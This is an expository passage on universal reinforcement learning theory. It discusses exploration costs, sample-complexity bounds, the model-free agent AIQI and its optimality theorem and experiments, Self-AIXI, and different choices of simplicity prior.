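Low complexity and low difficulty don't guarantee that an agent can learn quickly. Suppose a door opens only for a particular random 20-bit password and gives no hint after a wrong guess. If an episode allows one guess, the shortest acceptable policy is a program that enters the password, so K and D are both about 20 bits plus a constant. Yet an agent that doesn't know the password faces 2^20 equally likely possibilities and needs about 500,000 guesses on average. No order of guessing improves this average. Trying simple passwords first would help only if whoever set the lock preferred them.

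A predictor that watches someone else guess at the lock makes only one error in half a million attempts if it always predicts that the door will stay shut. Solomonoff's guarantee on prediction errors is therefore compatible with almost no reward. A small number of errors shows that the agent can predict the results of its actions, but in this case it can predict only that its guesses will fail.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses an example of this kind to show that AIXI cannot have an error bound like the one for prediction. Only one of many possible outputs is correct, and for any policy there is an environment in which the policy tries all the wrong outputs first. The number of errors can then be about 2^K(μ), so no useful bound depends on K alone. This applies to every agent that doesn't know the answer in advance.

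Information from elsewhere can reduce the number of guesses the agent needs. If it finds a note with 15 of the 20 bits, 32 passwords remain, and it needs 16 or 17 guesses on average. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests more generally that, after enough informative observations x, such a bound can use K(μ | x), the length of the shortest description of the environment given x, in place of K(μ). K(μ | x) may be small even when K(μ) is large.

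The door could also click after each correct bit. The agent could then find the password one bit at a time, with at most 20 mistakes instead of hundreds of thousands. The clicks barely change K or D. How much exploration the agent needs depends on how much each action reveals, which neither K nor D measures.

A universal prior doesn't ensure that the agent explores at all. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually behave optimally in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is a counterexample.

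### Regret and sample complexity

In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) determine how much an agent must lose while it learns if it knows only that its environment is one of N arbitrary models. They count the time steps at which the agent's expected future reward, discounted by a factor γ per step, is more than ε below the best possible.

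Their algorithm keeps a list of the models that are still plausible. At each step it finds the policy whose predicted value differs most between two of these models. If the difference is large, the agent follows that policy for a while and compares the reward it gets with the two predictions. The algorithm removes a model from the list if its predictions are repeatedly wrong. If the difference is small, the agent follows the best policy for one of the remaining models. The algorithm tests predictions of total reward because, in a general environment, the same history never occurs twice, so the agent can't estimate the probability of what follows a history by counting.

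With high probability, the number of bad steps is at most about

N / (ε²(1 − γ)³),

multiplied by constants and logarithmic factors. Lattimore and colleagues also construct a set of N environments, in each of which a different action is slightly better than the rest, where no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The models of up to k bits can number about 2^k, so the cost of learning among them can grow exponentially with k. For a million models, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives about 10^11 steps. A predictor with equal prior weights on the same million models has an error bound proportional to log N, or 20 bits.

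This is a worst case, and structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Two environments with the same states may share most of their transitions, so observing one transition can rule out many models at once. Lattimore and colleagues note that for environments with S observable states, their general method gives a bound that is exponential in S, although the number of samples actually needed grows at most with the square of S. Mou, Wen and Chen (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with Policy Space Generalization*, assume instead that the best policy belongs to a known set. With a simulator, the number of samples their method needs grows linearly with the set's "eluder dimension", which roughly measures how often the best actions in some states can leave the best action in another state undetermined. This dimension doesn't automatically grow with the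 number of states or actions.

No agent has a single finite bound that covers all computable environments. A universal prior might still give a useful bound on average loss, but Kosoy has explained why this is hard to obtain. The natural quantity to bound is regret, which is how much less the agent earns than it would have if it had known the true environment from the start. Environments with traps have to be excluded first, since an agent can't learn from a mistake it can't recover from. Traps also cause a different problem for Lattimore and colleagues' count of suboptimal choices. An agent can keep this count low by jumping into a trap, because nothing it does afterwards matters and so none of its later choices are suboptimal.

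Even without traps, the regret bound is very weak. The universal prior contains families of environments that share a short program P and differ only in n arbitrary bits b, such as all locks with an n-bit password. Together, the members of such a family have a weight of about 2^−(length of P), even when n is large. Ten more bits make the password about a thousand times slower to guess but hardly change the family's weight. Regret compares the agent with a rival that knows both P and b, so the rival opens the lock at once.

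Kosoy proposes an easier comparison. A shortest description can often be split into a program that contains the regularities and a string b of arbitrary data, without making the total noticeably longer. Kosoy calls the shortest such program, P, the "sophisticated core" and groups together all hypotheses that share it. The rival then knows P but not b. In the lock example, the rival knows that the door needs a 20-bit password but still has to guess it, so a learner that works out how the lock operates soon does about as well as its rival. The agent needs as many guesses as before, but the new definition separates the loss that better learning could have avoided from the loss that no agent without the password could avoid.

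## Universal agents that do not put their prior on environments

Legg and Hutter's argument for weighting environments by complexity assumes that an agent's hypotheses describe environments. This is true of AIXI and, according to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), of every other agent previously proved optimal in general environments. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning the agent learns how much reward to expect from an action, or which action to take, without modelling the environment. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), brings this approach to the general theory. Its prior is over ways of predicting its own future reward.

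### Predicting returns

AIQI uses a discount factor γ instead of Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward. The return at step t is the discounted sum of the next H rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

R = (1 − γ)(r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^(H−1) r_{t+H−1}).

AIQI rounds R down to z, one of M evenly spaced levels. A return-predictor takes the history and a possible next action and gives a probability for each level of z, but it doesn't predict observations. The return also depends on the agent's later actions, so a correct return-predictor gives the probabilities that hold when this particular agent takes the action and then continues to act as it usually does.

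Each return-predictor φ starts with a positive prior weight ω(φ), and the mixture ψ averages their predictions using these weights. Once the agent knows the actual return z, the weight of φ becomes

ω(φ) · φ(z) / ψ(z).

Suppose two return-predictors have equal weight, and one gives the actual return a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. The mixture gives it 0.5, so the updated weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A return-predictor can use observations as inputs, but it doesn't lose weight for failing to predict them.

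AIQI can't update on a return immediately, because the return depends on later rewards. With H = 4, the return for step 9 includes the rewards of steps 9 to 12, so it isn't available when the agent chooses its action at step 10. AIQI therefore inserts past returns into the history only once every N steps, where N is at least H. With N = 4, the prediction at step 10 uses the returns for steps 2 and 6, and the return for step 6 needs only the rewards up to step 9. A separate mixture handles steps 3, 7, 11 and so on, so there are N mixtures in all.

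AIQI calculates the expected return of each action under the mixture. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest expected return, and with probability τ it picks at random from all the actions. The exploration rate τ never falls. AIQI predicts how well its current behaviour will do after each action, without simulating the environment or planning ahead. Picking the best action gradually changes the behaviour that it is predicting.

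### The grain of truth

Kim and Lee's guarantee has one main condition, called a grain of truth. Every mixture must include the correct return-predictor, which gives the true probabilities of the returns when AIQI itself acts in the environment. This condition is circular, because AIQI's behaviour depends on its mixtures. The class of all computable return-predictors may not include the correct one, because a mixture over the whole class is uncomputable and the agent that uses it may be too.

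The known solution is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. It answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. If the class contains every return-predictor computable with this oracle, then AIQI is also computable with the oracle, and the class contains the correct return-predictor.

Given a grain of truth, Theorem 4.6 states that for any ε > 0 there are settings of AIQI with the following property. With probability 1, from some step onwards, AIQI's expected return is always within ε of the best that any policy could achieve from the same history. Sufficient settings are

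- τ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10,
- M ≥ 10/(ε(1 − γ)),
- H large enough that γ^H ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10,
- N ≥ H + log(ε/5)/log γ.

For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, AIQI may explore at most once in 1,000 steps on average, and it needs 1,000 return levels, a horizon of 66 steps and a period of at least 104.

The proof first shows that the mixture's predictions converge to the correct ones, because the correct return-predictor has positive weight. AIQI then almost always picks the action whose expected return is highest if it behaves as usual afterwards. This alone doesn't make it optimal, because a better plan might start with an action that helps only if the agent's later behaviour also changes. But AIQI takes every action with at least a small probability, so its predictions also become accurate along any such plan. If no single change improves its behaviour at any point along the plan, the whole plan can't improve it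 much either. The gap between N and H leaves enough steps to follow a plan until discounting makes the rest unimportant.

Kim and Lee cite a proof that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can have this guarantee when ε is below 1/4. AIQI gets the guarantee by taking random exploratory actions forever, and these will eventually lead it into a trap if one always remains within reach. The theorem still holds afterwards because it compares AIQI only with what is possible from inside the trap.

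The theorem also gives no bound on how long learning takes. With the settings above and two actions, the proof requires the mixture's predictions to be accurate to within about 10^−129 before the guarantee applies. The theorem doesn't favour simple hypotheses either. As with Solomonoff's predictor, the proof uses only the fact that the correct hypothesis has positive weight.

Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI eventually comes within ε of the best expected return in AIXI's mixture environment ξ. An agent can therefore become nearly optimal under a prior over environments without having such a prior itself. This doesn't guarantee a high Υ, because Legg and Hutter's measure counts rewards from the first step.

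### Learning from another agent's behaviour

AIXI has an advantage over AIQI when it learns from a history that another policy produced. If any agent can learn to act optimally from such histories in every environment of a class, AIXI can too. This property is called self-optimisation, and Kim and Lee prove in Theorem 4.10 that AIQI lacks it.

In a small version of their counterexample, each episode has two actions. The reward comes at the end and is 1 if both actions are A, 0 if only the first is A, and 0.3 if the first is anything else. The earlier policy starts with a random action, and after an A it chooses A again 15% of the time. Episodes that start with A therefore earn 0.15 on average, and the others earn 0.3.

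AIQI learns these averages correctly and concludes that it shouldn't start with A, because the averages describe what happens when the earlier policy chooses the second action. An agent with a model of the environment would predict that playing A twice earns 1. If AIQI generates its own history and has a grain of truth, Theorem 4.6 applies and AIQI eventually finds the better plan.

### Experiments with a computable version

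Kim and Lee also built AIQI-CTW, a version of AIQI that a computer can run. It replaces the universal mixture with context tree weighting, which efficiently averages over many Markov models with different memory lengths. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that also models the environment with context tree weighting and plans by simulating possible futures. The tests included rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays rock again after winning with rock and otherwise plays at random. Other tests were Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards, and a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal square.

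| Setting | Rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | 4×4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon and period (H = N) | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Return levels (M) | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Context depth, both agents | 32 | 42 | 96 |
| Simulations per decision, MC-AIXI-CTW | 200 | 200 | 40 |

Each experiment used eight random seeds. AIQI-CTW played 100,000 steps, and its exploration rate started at 0.999 and fell to a minimum of 0.01. MC-AIXI-CTW played 10,000 steps, the first 5,000 of which were its learning period. Given the same computing time, AIQI-CTW did better in all three games, mainly because it runs no simulations and so decides much faster.

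The experiments show that predicting returns can save computation, but not that it needs less experience. Kim and Lee reduced the number of simulations in the grid to save time, and they note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The optimality theorem doesn't cover these runs because it requires N to be larger than H.

### Why a simple return is neither low complexity nor low difficulty

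Kim and Lee allow any prior with positive weights. If AIQI's prior gives each return-predictor the weight 2^−length, it favours short descriptions of how the return depends on the history and the next action. The length of the correct description depends on the agent as well as the environment, so it equals neither K(μ) nor D(μ).

Suppose a lock has an irregular password of 1,000 bits and gives a reward only if the agent enters all of it correctly. An agent that always enters zeros never opens the lock, so the short rule "the return is zero" predicts all its returns. Another agent knows the password but occasionally enters a wrong digit. Predicting its returns requires telling right digits from wrong ones, which takes about 1,000 bits. The environment is the same for both agents, so K and D are about 1,000 in both cases.

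The return can also be more complex than the environment. If the left of two buttons always gives a reward, K and D are both tiny. But when an agent presses the buttons according to an irregular list of 1,000 choices, predicting its returns well requires knowing much of the list.

A fixed program describes AIQI's own behaviour. A program with the reflective oracle can combine this description with a description of the environment to calculate the probability of every return. If both the return-predictor and the environment's description can use the oracle, the correct return-predictor for AIQI is therefore at most a constant longer than the environment's shortest description. This is an inference from the construction, and it parallels the upper bound on D.

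Return-predictors, like Kosoy's partial claims about an environment, are hypotheses, not solutions. AIQI is therefore compatible with Legg and Hutter's view that Occam's razor applies to hypotheses. But AIQI undermines their further premise that a hypothesis must model the whole environment, at least for an agent with unlimited time to learn.

### Self-AIXI and beliefs about one's own behaviour

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that keeps AIXI's prior over environments and adds a prior over policies, including its own. After each step, the agent updates the environment prior on what it observed and the policy prior on what it did. The policy mixture ζ then predicts the agent's future actions in the same way that the environment mixture ξ predicts the environment's responses.

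AIXI searches through all possible plans. Self-AIXI looks for the best next action only, and assumes that it will behave afterwards as ζ predicts:

next action = the action *a* that maximises Q(*a*), the expected return in ξ after taking *a* and then following ζ.

The chosen action is at least as good as ζ's average choice. Self-AIXI then learns to predict this slightly better behaviour and uses it as the starting point for further improvement. In experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

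Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's if its own policy is in the policy class and it is "sensible off-policy". The second condition requires the agent's expected shortfall from optimal play after the worst available next action to be less than 1/γ times its expected shortfall after its own action. For γ = 0.9, the first shortfall can be at most about 11% larger than the second.

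Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that this condition practically assumes the conclusion. In Wyeth's example, an agent on one island would prefer to be on another. It swims well, but it isn't sure that it would choose to swim once in the water. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. An agent that thinks it has a 40% chance of swimming after a jump expects only 0.4 from jumping, so it stays and never finds out that it would swim. AIXI doesn't have this problem because it plans the jump and the swim together.

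Reflective oracles can ensure that the agent's own policy is in the class, but they don't remove this kind of self-distrust. Wyeth proposed a convergence theorem that explicitly assumes self-trust, but later marked its proof as broken.

Kim and Lee use exploration to solve the problem. Their version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with probability τ, as AIQI does. If the island situation keeps recurring, the agent sometimes jumps by chance, then almost always chooses to swim, and so learns to expect that it will swim. Kim and Lee prove that this agent is eventually ε-optimal without the "sensible off-policy" condition, as long as its classes contain the true environment and its own policy. Exploring at a fixed rate always reduces reward somewhat, but the steps of the proof limit the eventual loss to about 2τ/(1 − γ), which is 0.02 for τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9.

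Self-AIXI's second prior describes what the agent expects to do. This differs from the preference for simple policies that Demski asked about, which concerns what the agent ought to do. If the prior favours short policies, "jump and sink" and "jump and swim" get similar weights, and expecting to follow the first can keep the agent from ever trying the second.

One can also replace the two priors with a single prior over worlds that contain the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls such a world a universe and gives simpler universes more weight. If another agent in the environment runs the same 500-bit program as the agent, two separate priors penalize the program's length twice, while the joint prior penalizes it roughly once. The joint prior therefore favours worlds with similar agents, and an agent's choices become evidence about what others will do. In a prisoner's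 dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent can cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

Wyeth argues that if the separate and joint priors both cover everything that a program with a reflective oracle can compute, the probabilities they assign to any history differ by at most a constant factor. An agent that starts with separate priors can therefore still learn that its behaviour and its environment are connected.

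### Learning the reference machine

*Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2014) proposes changing the language that defines simplicity. Program lengths depend on the reference machine, so Occam's razor can't be true of the world on every machine. The paper instead treats the razor as an instruction to find a machine that makes it true. On this machine, both the environment and good policies should have short programs.

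They learn the machine step by step, using a generalisation of the idea behind expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities with the current settings and adjusting the settings to fit those estimates.

In a simplified procedure for policies alone, each policy π starts with weight 2^−(length of π). Each round multiplies every weight by the policy's success rate, rescales the weights, and chooses a new machine on which the program lengths match them. The weights change just as they do when an agent conditions on repeated success, so the 20-bit policy that succeeds 90% of the time again overtakes the 10-bit policy that succeeds 60% of the time after 18 rounds. After 40 rounds, the better policy's program is about 13 bits shorter than the other's. Program length then reflects past success, so preferring short programs no longer sacrifices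 reward.

Using one machine for both purposes risks wishful thinking. A machine that makes "press the left button" short may also shorten the description of a world where pressing it is rewarded. The agent would then consider that world more probable partly because its preferred policy succeeds there. To avoid this, the lengths of environment descriptions would have to depend only on observations. An examiner also can't choose the machine for Υ this way, because a learned machine suits one environment and the examiner has to compare agents across many.

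### One picture, four priors

The environment with an irrelevant 1,000-bit picture and two buttons, of which only the left one gives reward, shows how these priors differ. Suppose the rules for the buttons take 50 bits and the policy "always press left" takes 12. Suppose also that AIQI has settled on pressing left except when it explores at random, and that a rule for its returns takes 80 bits. These figures are invented, but their order of magnitude is plausible.

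| Agent | What counts as simple | Length in this environment |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The world | About 1,050 bits |
| AIQI | The return, given the agent's behaviour | About 80 bits |
| Self-AIXI | The world and, separately, the agent's behaviour | About 1,050 bits and 12 bits |
| Agent with a learned machine | The world and good behaviour, after adapting the machine | Both short, because the machine can have the picture and the policy built in |

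AIQI's rule is longer than the policy because it has to cover both buttons, the discounting, and the effect of later random presses. The rule doesn't have to store the picture. While AIQI is still learning, the picture might influence its choices and therefore its returns, but a return-predictor can read the picture from the history.

Not having to model observations matters mainly for agents with limited memory and computing time. MC-AIXI-CTW has to model the observations as well as the rewards, while AIQI-CTW updates its models only on the bits that encode returns.

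Not having to predict the picture becomes a disadvantage if the picture and the rewards follow a common rule. Unlike AIXI's hypotheses, AIQI's return-predictors gain no weight by predicting the picture, and each mixture receives only one return every N steps.
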